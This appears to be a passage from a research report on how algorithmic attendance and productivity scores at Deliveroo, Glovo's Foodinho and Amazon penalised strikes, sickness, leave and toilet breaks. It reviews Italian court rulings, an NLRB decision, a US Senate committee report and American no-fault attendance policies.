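Reiber and colleagues dropped a fifth tactic, "stalling", because it emerged meaningfully only at Amazon. It comes closer to an automated penalty for protected conduct than the four they kept. Its main example, from Teke Wiggin's study of the union drive at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, was an automated personnel system that denied workers the accommodations they needed. The four remaining categories are therefore good evidence that employers use technology against unions, but only indirect evidence about productivity scores.

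People who hold the control view doubt that exemptions will work, because an employer that benefits from a score has no reason to make them generous. Frerick and colleagues want the National Labor Relations Board to treat algorithmic management as unlawful in itself under Section 8(a)(1), so workers would not have to prove the employer's motive.

### A lawful and useful practice

In February 2023 the administrative court in Hannover accepted Amazon's case for monitoring workers at its warehouse in Winsen, near Hamburg, and overturned a ban imposed by the data protection authority of Lower Saxony. Workers there record each step with a handheld scanner, and software links the steps to their individual profiles. The authority had barred Amazon from collecting this performance data continuously, minute by minute, and from using it to build profiles or in feedback talks and process analyses.

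Heuking's *Unlimited Monitoring of Employees?!* (2023), a law firm's commentary on the judgment, reports that the site has between 1,700 and 2,200 workers, depending on the season, and dispatches about 153 parcels a minute. About four hours pass between a customer's order and the handover to the carrier. Amazon told the court that it used the data to move workers between areas when performance fluctuated, to identify who needed training, and to give feedback and make personnel decisions on an objective basis. The court accepted all three purposes. It held that goods could pile up without real-time figures and that no milder method would prevent this. It also thought that feedback based on aggregated data would be worse for both workers and Amazon.

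The court considered whether the monitoring put workers under constant pressure to perform, and decided that the pressure was not unreasonable. DFN's *Infobrief Recht 6 / 2023* (2023), a legal newsletter for German research institutions, summarises the court's reasons. Amazon collected the data openly and did not record conversations or physical movements. Managers did not base personnel decisions on the figures alone, but also considered a worker's other skills and personal qualities. Some of the employees who testified said that the recording was no great burden and that they valued objective feedback and fair decisions. The current and former chairs of the works council, which represents employees within a German company, also gave evidence, and the council supported the system.

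Fairness may be the strongest part of this case. Without figures, discipline and promotion depend more on a supervisor's impressions, and a supervisor who dislikes unions can act on that without leaving much trace. A worker under such a supervisor may prefer even a crude score. Employers can also cite a large literature on the economic benefits of algorithms. Kellogg and colleagues, who criticise this literature for neglecting employers' control over workers, summarise its findings as better decisions, smoother coordination and faster organisational learning. Many of their examples, however, concern customers, medical images or investments rather than the scoring of workers.

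Employers also argue that the rules leave workers enough room. Deliveroo told the Bologna court that riders could cancel a session until it began, or log in almost fifteen minutes late, without harming their statistics, and that a striking rider could log in and make no deliveries. The court did not accept this defence. Germany has been discussing reform of employee data protection for years. In its entry in the parliament's lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *Beschäftigtendatenschutzgesetz* (2024), Amazon asks for a law that is legally certain, balanced, practical and friendly to innovation, and does not oppose legislation as such.

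The research on union busting is partly open to the charge that critics generalise from exceptions. Reiber and colleagues chose campaigns in which technology had already been reported to play a significant role, so their counts cannot show how common the tactics are among employers in general. They deliberately left out employers' statements, and their first author had helped to organise the union at Boston University. They disclose all this, and defend the omission on the grounds that employers' accounts often contradict those of workers. Starbucks, for example, denied that it had closed stores because of unionisation, but the National Labor Relations Board found otherwise.

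Frerick and colleagues cite surveys in which union organisers reported that employers used electronic surveillance in 14% of union elections in 1999 and 32% in 2021. Even in 2021, organisers reported no such surveillance in about two-thirds of elections, although they can report only what they notice.

The Hannover judgment supports a narrower conclusion than employers may want to draw. The court weighed privacy against business interests under data protection law, and did not decide whether Amazon had penalised anyone for a break, an illness or a strike. The workers were not parties to the case. German law gives works council members special protection against dismissal, so the chairs may have felt less pressure from the figures than a newcomer would. Heuking calls the court's standard "extremely generous", contrasts it with the stricter approach of labour courts and data protection authorities,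 and warns that it does not automatically apply to firms with different logistics.

The state authority disagreed with the court. Its head, Barbara Thiel, argued in a press release the next day that the pressure on workers outweighed Amazon's economic interest (LfD Niedersachsen, *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen*, 2023). The authority appealed to the higher administrative court in Lüneburg, so the judgment did not become final. LfD Niedersachsen (2024) still listed the case as pending there, and also listed a €32 million fine that the French data protection authority had imposed on Amazon that January.

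The legal basis of the judgment has also become less secure. In March 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a provision in the state of Hesse did not meet the requirements of European data protection law, and that provision closely resembles the federal one the Hannover court had relied on. The outcome may still stand, because the Hannover court had said that the general European rules would also permit the monitoring.

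### Where the views can be tested

The three views imply different expectations about four questions. The people who hold these views have not stated the expectations as predictions, so the entries below are inferred from their reasoning.

| Question | Error of measurement | Instrument of control | Lawful and useful practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do scores penalise protected conduct in fact? | Yes, wherever protected time stays in the count | Yes, and organisers may suffer most | Rarely |
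| Do employers know? | Not until someone shows them | Yes, and they accept or exploit it | They know that scores can misfire, and provide for it |
| Do the systems learn to do it? | They can, without anyone intending it | They need not, because a fixed rule is enough | No, they apply rules that people set and can correct |
| Are exemptions enough? | Yes, if they cover every protected reason | No, because employers will apply them narrowly or find other grounds | Yes, together with managers' judgement |

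The best evidence on the first question would come from comparing workers who lost the same number of minutes for different reasons. If the harm is purely an error, a worker who spent twenty minutes on a petition should be treated the same as one who spent twenty minutes looking for a missing trolley. Harsher treatment of the petitioner would suggest that the employer is using the score deliberately. Equal treatment would not rule out the milder version of the control view, in which the employer keeps a neutral score because it likes the result. If a manager waived both workers' warnings, that would support the employers' account.

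An employer's response to learning that its score penalises protected conduct is better evidence of its attitude than the score itself. An employer that has made a mistake normally corrects it once it finds out. Delay is ambiguous, since a correction may be expensive or difficult, but it is easier to interpret if we look at which kinds of conduct are still penalised. A firm that quickly stops counting safety reports as idle time but keeps deducting points for strikes is protecting only the conduct it values.

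Whether a system learns from data matters most to the error view, which would be stronger if a system fitted to attendance records came to disfavour strikers without anyone having asked for it. Fixed rules are compatible with all three views and may be more common. Because Deliveroo did not disclose how its system worked, Purificato can only hypothesise that it may have used artificial intelligence to forecast demand but simple fixed rules to calculate riders' scores. With tools such as the Whole Foods heat map, by contrast, someone chose to predict the risk of unionisation, whether or not the tools learn from data.

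The effects of an exemption can help test the three views over time. If missing information was the whole problem, penalties for protected conduct should fall once an exemption covers it, and workers should begin to use the right again. If the control view is right, the employer will interpret the exemption strictly, demand proof that workers are reluctant to give, or discipline the same people on other grounds. If existing safeguards already work, as some employers say, a new exemption should change very little. But a small change could also mean that workers did not trust the exemption enough to rely on it.

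## Strikes, sickness and leave under attendance and reliability scores

Missed shifts are a good test of whether scores penalise protected conduct in practice, because the employer's system logs the absence, the reason is often undisputed, and the worker's loss is easy to see. Judges in Italy and the United States have examined several of these scoring systems and found that they put strikers at a disadvantage. The results for sickness and family leave vary more, because some employers' written policies exempt them.

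### How Deliveroo ranked its riders

Until November 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy could book their working hours a week ahead, in slots that the platform opened every Monday. According to the order of the Tribunale di Bologna (2021), dated 31 December 2020, the 15% of riders with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m. and the next 25% from 3 p.m. The other 60% had to wait until 5 p.m. and choose from the remaining slots.

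Two indices determined a rider's place. The reliability index fell when a rider did not log in within the first fifteen minutes of a booked session. Riders had to travel to the booked delivery zone to log in, because the app checked the phone's location. The participation index counted how often a rider was available at the busiest times, from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. Deliveroo calculated the statistics over fourteen working days.

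The unions said that riders lost points if they cancelled less than 24 hours before a session, and Deliveroo denied it. But the company warned riders on its own website that the day of a late cancellation would still count among the fourteen and might lower their statistics. Its only witness, Martino Madelli, eventually accepted that a late cancellation could affect participation, though not reliability. Deliveroo never disclosed the formula. The judge, Chiara Zompì, held that the company had to prove how the formula worked, and found that riders could lose points for cancelling late.

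A rider whose rank fell could lose most of a week's work. Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, had booked in all three time windows and estimated that the first allowed up to 40 hours a week, the second 13 to 17, and the third one or two. He said his reliability score fell from 86% to 81% after late cancellations one weekend, which moved him from the second window to the third. These are one rider's recollections, but Madelli agreed that riders in the first window had more choice.

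If reliability was the share of booked sessions that a rider attended, a rider with twenty bookings would lose five percentage points by striking during one of them. Rank decided the booking window, as under a percentile threshold, so a strike that everyone joined would have left the order much the same. The first few riders to join were at the greatest risk of falling in the ranking.

### Why the court found indirect discrimination

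Three local unions of the CGIL, an Italian trade union confederation, brought the case without naming any rider who had lost work. Italian law allows this when a practice affects a group whose members are not readily identifiable. Zompì had to decide whether discrimination law covered the riders and whether it covered strikes. A 2019 statute had expressly extended discrimination law to self-employed delivery riders. On strikes, Zompì followed a January 2020 ruling by Italy's Court of Cassation that the protected ground of "personal beliefs" includes taking part in union activity.

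The unions could have used Italy's older law against anti-union conduct. In *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e tutela dei lavoratori*, Borzaga and Mazzetti (2022) explain that the unions chose discrimination law partly because it covers indirect and collective discrimination and requires less proof from the claimant. The choice was prudent. Purificato recounts that in February 2021 a court in Florence refused to let unions use the older law against Deliveroo, because it did not regard the riders as employees. A few weeks later, a Milan court took the opposite view of that law in a case about another group of platform workers.

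Once the unions had presented facts that suggested discrimination, Deliveroo had to disprove it. Zompì rejected the company's suggestion that strikers could log in and deliver nothing, because they would still have to turn up at the workplace, which is incompatible with withdrawing their labour completely. A rider who was ill or looking after a sick child would also struggle to turn up.

Cancelling a day ahead would not have helped strikers either, because it would have given Deliveroo time to replace them and removed the economic pressure that makes a strike worthwhile. Italian law also allows strikes without notice. Deliveroo pointed out that riders could log in without booking, but this worked only where unbooked slots remained, and Prisco had never found one.

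Zompì concluded that the system was indirectly discriminatory because it ignored the reasons for an absence. She did not have to find that anyone at Deliveroo wanted to harm strikers. The company already made corrections after some accidents and technical failures, which in her view proved that it could make allowances and had chosen not to for strikes or illness.

Deliveroo could still have won by justifying the system, but it argued only in general terms that the riders were self-employed and that the system freed unused sessions for others. Zompì answered that the unions objected because riders could not excuse an absence by proving a legally protected reason for it. The unions were not attacking the booking system itself or its incentive to cancel early.

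Legal scholars disagree about whether this discrimination is direct or indirect. Carinci's *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano* classes the Bologna case as direct discrimination on union grounds, whereas De Petris (2024) treats algorithmic discrimination as indirect. The distinction matters because employers have far less room to justify direct discrimination.

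The court awarded the unions €50,000, which reflected the system's nationwide use and was meant to deter as well as compensate. It also told Deliveroo to publish the order on its website and an extract in a national newspaper. It did not order the company to stop using priority booking, because Deliveroo had ended it on 2 November 2020, almost eleven months after the unions sued. Deliveroo had asked Zompì to close the case for that reason, but she refused because the company still denied that the system had been discriminatory.

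After the ruling, Deliveroo made the same point in public. Lomas's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the judgment concerned "a historic optional booking model" that the company no longer used in Italy or elsewhere. That was correct, but it did not address the finding that the model had disadvantaged strikers while it was in use.

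The court based its finding on how the system worked, which the parties mostly agreed on. It did not compare any striker's statistics before and after a strike, and it decided the case in a summary procedure. There was also some evidence that the system discouraged riders from striking. Silvia Simoncini, an official of one of the unions, testified that whenever the union proposed a strike, riders objected that they would lose future work as well as the day's pay. Her testimony is second-hand and comes from a party to the case, but riders who faced losses like those Prisco described would have had good reason to object.

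### Foodinho and the right to choose how to strike

Foodinho, the Italian company of the delivery platform Glovo, gave its couriers an "excellence" score that worked similarly. *Dispatch No. 35*, a commentary on an earlier Palermo case about a Glovo courier, called the loss of rank "an unorthodox disciplinary sanction". On 17 November 2023, the Tribunale di Palermo (2023) ruled on the score itself in a case brought by local branches of the same three unions.

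The score combined customer ratings, the number of deliveries in the previous 28 days, work at dinner time on weekends and holidays, and no-shows for booked slots. Couriers with higher scores could book earlier. Foodinho argued that this hardly mattered, because few slots filled up and no-shows accounted for only 5% of the score.

The judge, Fabio Montalto, replied that an infrequent disadvantage is still a disadvantage, and that choosing hours before other couriers is a benefit even if it brings no extra orders. He also noticed that the company's case was inconsistent, because Foodinho defended the no-show penalty as protecting couriers who wanted the slot and could not get it, which assumes that slots do run out.

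Foodinho said that couriers could strike by checking in and refusing every order, as they had in the past. Montalto accepted that this was a lawful way to strike but held that the company could not make it the only one, and that couriers were equally free to stay away. Absent couriers could tell Foodinho the reason, but this made no difference because declaring a strike was also just one of several lawful ways to conduct it.

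Montalto went further on this point than Zompì, who objected that riders had no way to excuse a protected absence. A form for declaring a strike might have met Zompì's objection, but it would not have met Montalto's. Yet it is hard to see how a platform could exempt strikers from a no-show penalty if nobody told it about the strike. A platform could avoid the problem by dropping the penalty, or by removing its effect on booking, as Deliveroo had done.

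The other criteria affected couriers who were ill or had less time to work. Someone who normally works every day and is ill for seven of the 28 days will complete about a quarter fewer deliveries. Montalto found that the delivery count and the high-demand hours discriminated indirectly against people who were less productive or available because of disability, age or family duties. The high-demand hours also disadvantaged observant Jews, who could not work on Saturdays. Foodinho did not know its couriers' circumstances, but Montalto did not accept this as a defence for a company that made couriers compete for hours.

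Montalto awarded the unions €40,000 and ordered Foodinho to consult them and then draw up a plan to remove the effects of the discrimination. He refused to add a penalty of €500 for each day of delay because compliance would require a substantial reorganisation. He also rejected a claim about the app's facial-recognition check, which allowed couriers more failed attempts in some cities than in others. Couriers in different cities did not compete for the same slots, and the number of attempts allowed varied with the company's findings about illegal account-sharing.

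As in Bologna, the unions identified no courier who had lost work, and Montalto held that a real potential for harm was enough. The rulings establish that both systems penalised strikes by design, but not how many riders moved down or how many hours they lost. Neither company gave a detailed business reason for ignoring why riders were absent. A platform that could prove it needed to do so might have a stronger defence.

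### Amazon's bank of unpaid time

Amazon gives many of its hourly workers in the United States a bank of "unpaid time" (UPT) to cover unexpected absences. If a worker misses part of a shift and has not applied another kind of leave, the timekeeping system automatically deducts the missed time from the bank. A worker whose balance falls below zero faces a review that can end in dismissal. An early version of the policy gave workers 20 hours every quarter. Since April 2024, they have started with 10 hours and earned five minutes for each hour worked.

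Decision JD-09-25, which the National Labor Relations Board (2025) issued on 12 February 2025, describes how Amazon applied the policy to strikes. Arthur Amchan, an administrative law judge who hears cases for the Board and recommends outcomes, wrote the decision. It covers nine cases from nine states, all about walkouts in 2022 and 2023. The parties agreed on most of the facts.

Amazon exempted absences that its leave policy excused, including leave under the Family and Medical Leave Act. No version of the UPT policy mentioned strikes, though each included a general statement about complying with the law. The difference may be partly because workers normally apply for medical leave, which gives the employer a category to enter in the timekeeping system, while the policy had no such category for walkouts.

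On 1 June 2022 about ten workers walked out of Amazon's delivery station in Bellmawr, New Jersey. Amazon was closing the station and had assigned some of them to sites they had not asked for. They held a rally for about two hours, and one of them, Paul Blundell, then told managers that the strikers would return the next day. The attendance system deducted seven hours each from the balances of Blundell and three others named in the decision, including Lauren Barry, whose balance went from plus 2 hours to minus 5.

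Blundell asked for the hours back. The station manager, James Phillips, refused but said that nobody would lose their job over a negative balance caused by the strike. He also refused to put this in writing when Blundell asked. A human resources official, Bareeq Barqawi, gave a similar assurance and said that she could not delete the deduction. But Amazon's human resources partners had been able to remove such deductions since December 2021 by recoding the absence, which made the system recalculate the balance without the deduction.

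In November 2023, a worker in Illinois named Drew Duzinskas told Amazon about a walkout the day before it took place and asked the company not to deduct any hours. The system still deducted hours from some workers.

Amchan found the policy lawful as written because it was neutral and an employee reading it would not reasonably conclude that it forbade or interfered with protected activity. It therefore passed both the *Stericycle* test and the Board's more lenient earlier test. But Amchan found that Amazon had broken the law in applying the policy, because it restored hours for other exempt absences but not for strikes. Amazon could keep the automatic deduction, Amchan said, as long as it restored the hours by hand whenever it learned that the absence was a strike or other protected activity.

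This reasoning avoids much of the difficulty that a motive test creates for workers with low scores. Amchan compared the company's treatment of two kinds of absence and called the difference discriminatory, without looking for a manager who was hostile to strikers. He found a violation of Section 8(a)(1) in general, and also of Section 8(a)(3) at the two sites where the Board's prosecutors had alleged one. As at Deliveroo, the corrections the company made for some absences counted against it when it refused to make them for strikes. An employer that never corrected anything would be harder to challenge on this reasoning.

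### Harm without discipline

Amazon had not disciplined or dismissed any striker because of a negative balance, and none of the complaints alleged that it had. Barry, whose balance was minus 5, received no penalty. Amazon could therefore argue that the deductions had no real consequences.

Amchan found harm anyway, for several reasons. A lower balance brings a worker closer to dismissal even if it is still above zero. The loss is likely to make workers hesitate to strike again or to use their remaining hours for something else. Workers who cover the deduction with paid time off have less of it for other purposes. Amazon appeared to restore hours to strikers with negative balances, but it had not committed to doing so, and the policy allowed it to change the rules without notice.

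The size of the loss supports this reasoning. Under the 2024 rules, a worker would have to work 84 hours, or just over two full-time weeks, to earn back seven hours. A worker at minus 5 would have to work 60 hours to return to zero, and any uncovered illness or late bus in the meantime would lower the balance again.

Amchan relied on *Advance Pierre Foods* (2018), a Board decision on a similar question. A worker received an attendance point for a day on strike, which raised the worker's total from six to seven. The employer issued a written warning at six points and a final warning at ten, and could dismiss workers who went beyond ten. The seventh point led to no discipline, but the Board still found that the employer had violated Section 8(a)(1).

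Amchan inferred the deterrent effect. He described no worker who had stayed at work to avoid losing hours, and Section 8(a)(1) did not require him to find one. His decision is strong evidence that Amazon's system penalised strikers by reducing their balances, but weaker evidence that the reductions discouraged anyone from striking.

Amchan recommended that Amazon restore the hours of every affected worker, whether or not they asked, and post notices at all its facilities in the United States. A judge's recommendation becomes the Board's order only if the Board adopts it, which it does automatically when no party objects. In February 2025 the Teamsters (2025) correctly attributed the ruling to an administrative law judge, but a union press release in March 2026 said the Board had ruled. A judge's decision does not bind the Board in later cases, so other employers could dismiss it more easily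 than a Board ruling such as *Advance Pierre Foods*.

### The settlement of March 2026

In their March press release, the Teamsters (2026) announced a settlement with Amazon that the Board had mediated. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Restore Time Off Deductions for Striking Workers* (2026), Amazon rescinded attendance penalties for workers who took part in a "lawful strike, walkout, or other work stoppage". The union said Amazon would restore the deducted hours and workers could strike in future without losing any.

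The Teamsters say the settlement covers all of Amazon's roughly 1,300 facilities in the country, while Amazon told the trade publication FreightWaves that it covers 12. FreightWaves' *Teamsters, Amazon reach agreement on penalties for warehouse walkouts* reports both figures without explaining the difference. The figures might refer to different parts of the agreement, such as the sites where workers get hours back and the sites where the new rule applies. If Amazon's figure describes the whole agreement, strikers at most of its warehouses still have no promise from the company and would have to rely on the general law.

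Amazon admitted no wrongdoing and said it believed it had handled the situations appropriately. A separate case continues over its conduct towards union supporters at a San Francisco warehouse.

### No-fault attendance points

Amazon's UPT bank resembles the much older "no-fault" attendance policy, which employers can run with a spreadsheet. The employer gives a worker a point for each unplanned absence, late arrival or early departure, whatever the reason, and disciplines or dismisses anyone who collects too many. The policy penalises workers even though the term "no-fault" suggests that nobody is to blame for an absence.

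The broadest review of these policies is *Misled & Misinformed* (Bakst, Gedmark and Dinan, 2020), published by the American legal advocacy organisation A Better Balance. It analysed 66 employers' policies, which together covered an estimated 18 million workers. Some policies gave a point for clocking in one minute late. Others doubled the points for absences on weekends, holidays or busy days, and under some, two absences were enough to trigger discipline.

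Few of the policies were blind to every reason. Nearly all listed some absences that carried no points, often including jury duty and bereavement. The lists were much less complete for illness and disability:

- Over 80% of the policies did not make clear that workers would receive no points for absences that the Americans with Disabilities Act protects.
- Only one of the 66 made clear that workers could use family and medical leave during pregnancy.
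- More than a third did not mention medical documentation at all, and some of the others accepted a doctor's note only to reduce the points.
- Fewer than 10% described a way to have points removed.

A Shell Chemical policy in the review gave workers penalty points for disability-related absences unless the disability came from an injury at work or the Family and Medical Leave Act covered the absence. A worker too new to qualify for leave under the Act might still have had a right to time off under disability law. A policy that correctly exempts absences covered by one statute can therefore penalise absences that another protects.

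The review cannot show how common such policies are. Bakst and colleagues collected the policies from court files, public websites and workers who had called the organisation's helpline, so employers in disputes are probably overrepresented. They could not publish the full list of employers because workers supplied many of the policies in confidence. The percentages also describe only written policies, and an employer may waive points its handbook requires or give points it forbids.

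Leaving workers' rights out of a handbook can still do harm. Bakst and colleagues report that workplace policies are often workers' only source of information about their rights, and that very few of the callers they asked had a copy of the policy or could get one. They describe a worker in Florida who was told by a doctor to rest for three days but went to work after hearing that staying home would mean points.

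Amazon has also faced a claim that it counted leave it should have exempted. Robert Gillard, a former warehouse worker, alleged that he lost his job because of the company's attendance policy after he returned from medical leave. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Employee Settle Bias Class Action Over Attendance Policy* (2026), his complaint said that workers accrued points during approved medical, military and other protected leave. The parties told the court of a settlement in March 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. They conflict with the exemption described in the UPT decision, but a company can fail to apply an exemption in its written policy.

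### Leave that resets a clock

Federal rules forbid American employers to count family and medical leave under a no-fault attendance policy. In *Dyer v. Ventra Sandusky* (2019), a federal appeals court considered an employer that gave no penalty points for such leave but still left workers who took it worse off.

Ventra, a car-parts manufacturer in Ohio, dismissed workers who reached eleven attendance points and removed one point after every 30 days of perfect attendance. Holidays, bereavement leave and jury duty did not interrupt the 30 days, but family and medical leave reset the count to zero. Dyer, a worker there, took approved leave for severe migraines several times a month, so could rarely complete 30 days. Ventra eventually dismissed Dyer for too many points, all from absences other than the approved leave.

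To see how much the reset matters, suppose a worker with six points has no further unexcused absences for 180 days but takes one day of medical leave every 25 days. The worker takes seven days of leave in total.

| How the employer treats a day of leave | Points removed in 180 days | Points left |
|---|---|---|
| It counts towards the 30 days | 6 | 0 |
| It pauses the count | 5 | 1 |
| It resets the count to zero | 0 | 6 |

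If the count pauses, the worker has 173 days that qualify, enough to remove five points. If it resets, the longest run is 24 days and no points come off. A colleague who took no leave would be back at zero after the same six months. With a reset, the leave-taker would therefore face dismissal after six fewer unexcused absences than that colleague, even though none of the seven days of leave added a point.

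The lower court had sided with Ventra, but the appeals court disagreed. It treated the removal of points as an employment benefit and held that workers could not lose their progress towards it because they took protected leave. The count towards removal had to at least pause during the leave. The court sent the case back without a final decision on whether Ventra owed Dyer anything. Its ruling binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but any employer that rewards unbroken attendance could create the same problem.

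## Breaks, injury reports and complaints

A missed shift appears in an attendance record, but a toilet visit or a talk with a safety officer lasts minutes and often leaves only a gap between two scans. Whether the gap harms the worker depends on how the employer measures it and what a manager does about it.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from Amazon's warehouses, particularly from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee (HELP) under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The staff held 135 interviews and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers, and 285 documents from Amazon. The workers had chosen to come forward, so their accounts cannot show how common a practice is. The report is more reliable on Amazon's rules, because it often quotes the company's letters and files.

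### What Amazon measures during a shift

Amazon expects warehouse workers to meet a rate that varies by job, site and season. Workers at sites with robotic shelving told the Senate HELP Committee that they were expected to stow (put on shelves) up to 350 items an hour or pick up to 450. The reported rate for packing with a machine that heat-seals envelopes was 600 packages an hour, or one every six seconds.

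A toilet visit lowers the rate the same way it lowered Dana's. According to one worker in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, a scheduled 15-minute break also lowers it, and workers have to make up the time later in the shift. If two such breaks count as working time, someone who actually works nine hours has to handle about 317 items an hour to record a rate of 300.

Amazon also measures "takt time", the number of seconds between scans. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, including time spent in the toilet, stretching or waiting for a machine to work again. Over nine hours, that is about 2,490 scans. To make up for a ten-minute toilet visit, the worker has to save about a quarter of a second on every scan. For four such visits, the saving would have to be about a second per scan.

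Amazon tracks longer gaps as time off task, which it has defined in two ways. In 2020 it told members of Congress that time off task began after five minutes of unplanned time between scans. The newer definition, given to the committee in 2024, is based on "unknown idle time", which a worker accrues by being inactive at a workstation, or by being logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. Amazon now logs time off task only for workers with more than an hour of unknown idle time in a shift.

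Suppose a worker makes three toilet visits of 12 minutes each. This is 36 minutes of time off task under the old definition but none under the new one, because the total is less than an hour. The 36 minutes can still count as unknown idle time, for which Amazon also disciplines workers. Under the old definition, nine four-minute gaps would not have counted, even though they also add up to 36 minutes.

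Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* set out the penalties for time off task (TOT) that applied in 2019 at JFK8, a large warehouse on Staten Island, New York. The penalty depended on a worker's total TOT in one shift and any TOT warnings in the previous twelve months.

| Time off task in one shift | No earlier warning | After a first written warning | After a final written warning |
|---|---|---|---|
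| 30 to 59 minutes | First written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 60 to 119 minutes | Final written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 120 minutes or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

A worker could therefore lose their job after reaching half an hour off task three times in a year. The software showed each manager who had the most time off task on the shift, called the "top offender" in the guidelines, but did not impose penalties by itself. The manager then had to ask that worker about the gaps and could deduct time for "true barriers", such as a fault in labour tracking. If the explanation was valid, the manager could move on to the worker with the next-highest total. A worker with 35 minutes might not be questioned on a day when a colleague had 50. Regular hourly employees could appeal against some penalties after 90 days in the job, but agency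 workers could not.

Each week, Amazon also ranks entry-level workers by speed against others who do the same job at the same warehouse, and the slowest five percent may face discipline. The rule covers workers who have worked at least 160 hours for Amazon and at least five hours in the relevant job that week. The Senate HELP Committee found that automated systems start the disciplinary process and that repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though Amazon told the committee that dismissals were very rare.

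In 2020 the ranking picked out workers in the bottom five percent only if their rate was also half the expected rate or less. Someone who normally met the target would have had to lose half a shift to fall that low, so an ordinary toilet visit would rarely have determined whether a worker was picked out. It is unknown whether Amazon still applies this second condition. Without it, even short breaks can determine who gets a warning, as they did in the hypothetical warehouse with a cut-off of 275.3 items an hour.

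| Measure | How a toilet visit affects it | Where a manager may step in |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Adds time without output | May accept an explanation for a low rate or change how the system classifies the time |
| Seconds between scans | Raises the average | No specific deduction known |
| Idle time and time off task | Adds minutes if the gap is long enough to count | May deduct minutes after asking the worker about them |
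| Five percent ranking | Lowers the worker's rate relative to co-workers | May have some discretion before dismissal |

Amazon denies having quotas. In 2022 it called the idea a "misconception", and in June 2024 it said that its facilities had no "fixed quotas". The later statement may be literally true, since expected rates vary and a cut-off set by rank moves from week to week. But workers still have numbers to meet. One gave the committee a photograph of a whiteboard with expected rates of 250 and 600 an hour, and the committee's staff saw a similar board when they toured a warehouse in Maryland. In a 2020 letter to members of Congress, Amazon denied any quota requirements but described "target performance expectations". The wording matters legally because several states now regulate warehouse quotas.

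### Penalties for time in the toilet

The clearest record of a penalty comes from an Amazon warehouse in Washington State, where a worker accumulated 48 minutes of unknown idle time between 7:30 and 12:10 on 22 December 2023. The worker told a manager that several toilet visits were the reason. The manager deducted 14 minutes, and the worker received a first written warning for the remaining 34.

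According to the warning, which the Senate HELP Committee reproduces, the 14 minutes covered the walk to the toilet and back, so the manager seems to have excused the walk but counted the time in the toilet as idle. In the warning, the manager did not accuse the worker of lying, but may have doubted the explanation, since 48 minutes is a long time for one morning. The manager noted that the toilet was open and that the worker had stopped "for reasons within your control".

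Some managers at JFK8 had been more lenient. Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon's Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022) describes an example from March 2019 in which one worker had five gaps in an evening. Amazon did not count ten minutes in the toilet or five minutes of equipment trouble against the worker, but it did count ten minutes of talking to a colleague, a trip to the wrong floor and eleven minutes that the worker could not remember. The toilet visit and the conversation were equally long, so the reason for a gap clearly affected whether Amazon counted it. In another example from the same files, a manager noted that a worker had spent ten minutes in the toilet and then "coached" the worker on the policy.

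These records confirm that a toilet visit can count against a worker and that managers can prevent this. The records are too few to show how often either happens. No court examined the Washington warning, so it is unknown whether the warning broke the federal rule on toilet access.

A worker's chance of having time deducted depends partly on how well they remember it. Under the JFK8 guidelines, managers were supposed to raise the matter by the end of the worker's next shift. But workers told the committee that managers sometimes waited days or weeks, and Amazon's records include two delays of more than ten days. One worker timed every interruption on a watch, and another kept a notebook.

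Penalties also seem to vary with the need for staff. An internal chart shows that warnings for speed and errors fell from August 2019 through the holiday rush at the end of the year, then rose sharply in the first week of January. Amazon told the committee that it pauses "non-automated" warnings during the holiday peak. The same gap in work could therefore have different consequences in different months, although the pause evidently did not protect the worker in Washington, whose idle time occurred three days before Christmas.

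Dismissals are harder to link to toilet use. Vice obtained a list of 18 people whom JFK8 dismissed between 1 January and 25 February 2020 for more than two hours of time off task in a day. Their reasons for being away are not known. Amazon has said that fewer than 1% of its dismissals in 2019 were for time off task or missed rates. The figures are compatible, because a company that dismisses many people can dismiss 18 at one site for time off task and still stay below 1% overall.

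Amazon said that it dismissed about 300 full-time workers at a Baltimore warehouse for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018. The Verge reported the figure in 2019, and it became the basis of a widely repeated claim that Amazon's software fired 300 people for taking toilet breaks. Amazon did not say that any of them had lost their jobs for using the toilet. Some may have missed productivity targets partly because of toilet visits, but nobody has published figures on that.

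The claim that software fired workers has more support. A lawyer for Amazon told the National Labor Relations Board that the system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon added that supervisors could override it. The evidence supports saying that an automated system started dismissals for low productivity at one warehouse and that people could stop them, but the role of breaks is unknown.

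### Breaks that workers hide from the system

Some workers keep taking breaks but hide them from the system. *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, by EunJeong Cheon and Ingrid Erickson, describes this best. Over two years, Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 members, each from a different warehouse, across 12 American states. Most were in their twenties, and none was a manager. They had worked for Amazon for between six months and five years.

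One picker said colleagues opened a menu on the workstation screen before going to the toilet, because the system did not count the time since the last scan while the menu was open. Another worker arranged for a friend at a nearby station to walk over after two or three minutes and stow one item, so the system would not log a gap. Others left one item almost finished before a scheduled break and scanned it only when they came back, which lengthened their break by the time needed to prepare an item.

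A worker who uses these tricks has a normal score, so the records understate how often workers take breaks and how much effort they put into protecting those breaks. The tricks also depend on the job. Workers who restock stations or train newcomers don't scan items, so somebody has to enter a code for what they are doing. One trainer told Cheon that, without such a code, the computer would show no work. By the same logic, a worker who leaves a station to report a hazard would depend on someone to record the reason.

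That someone is usually a manager. Workers in the study called explaining a gap "bridging" dead time, and said that managers sometimes accepted an explanation and sometimes blamed them for things they could not control. The system wrongly recorded one worker as on break for an hour, but the worker avoided trouble because of a good relationship with management. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* concludes that workers found their managers less predictable than the software. If so, a worker on bad terms with a supervisor, perhaps because of an earlier complaint, has less protection against errors in the log.

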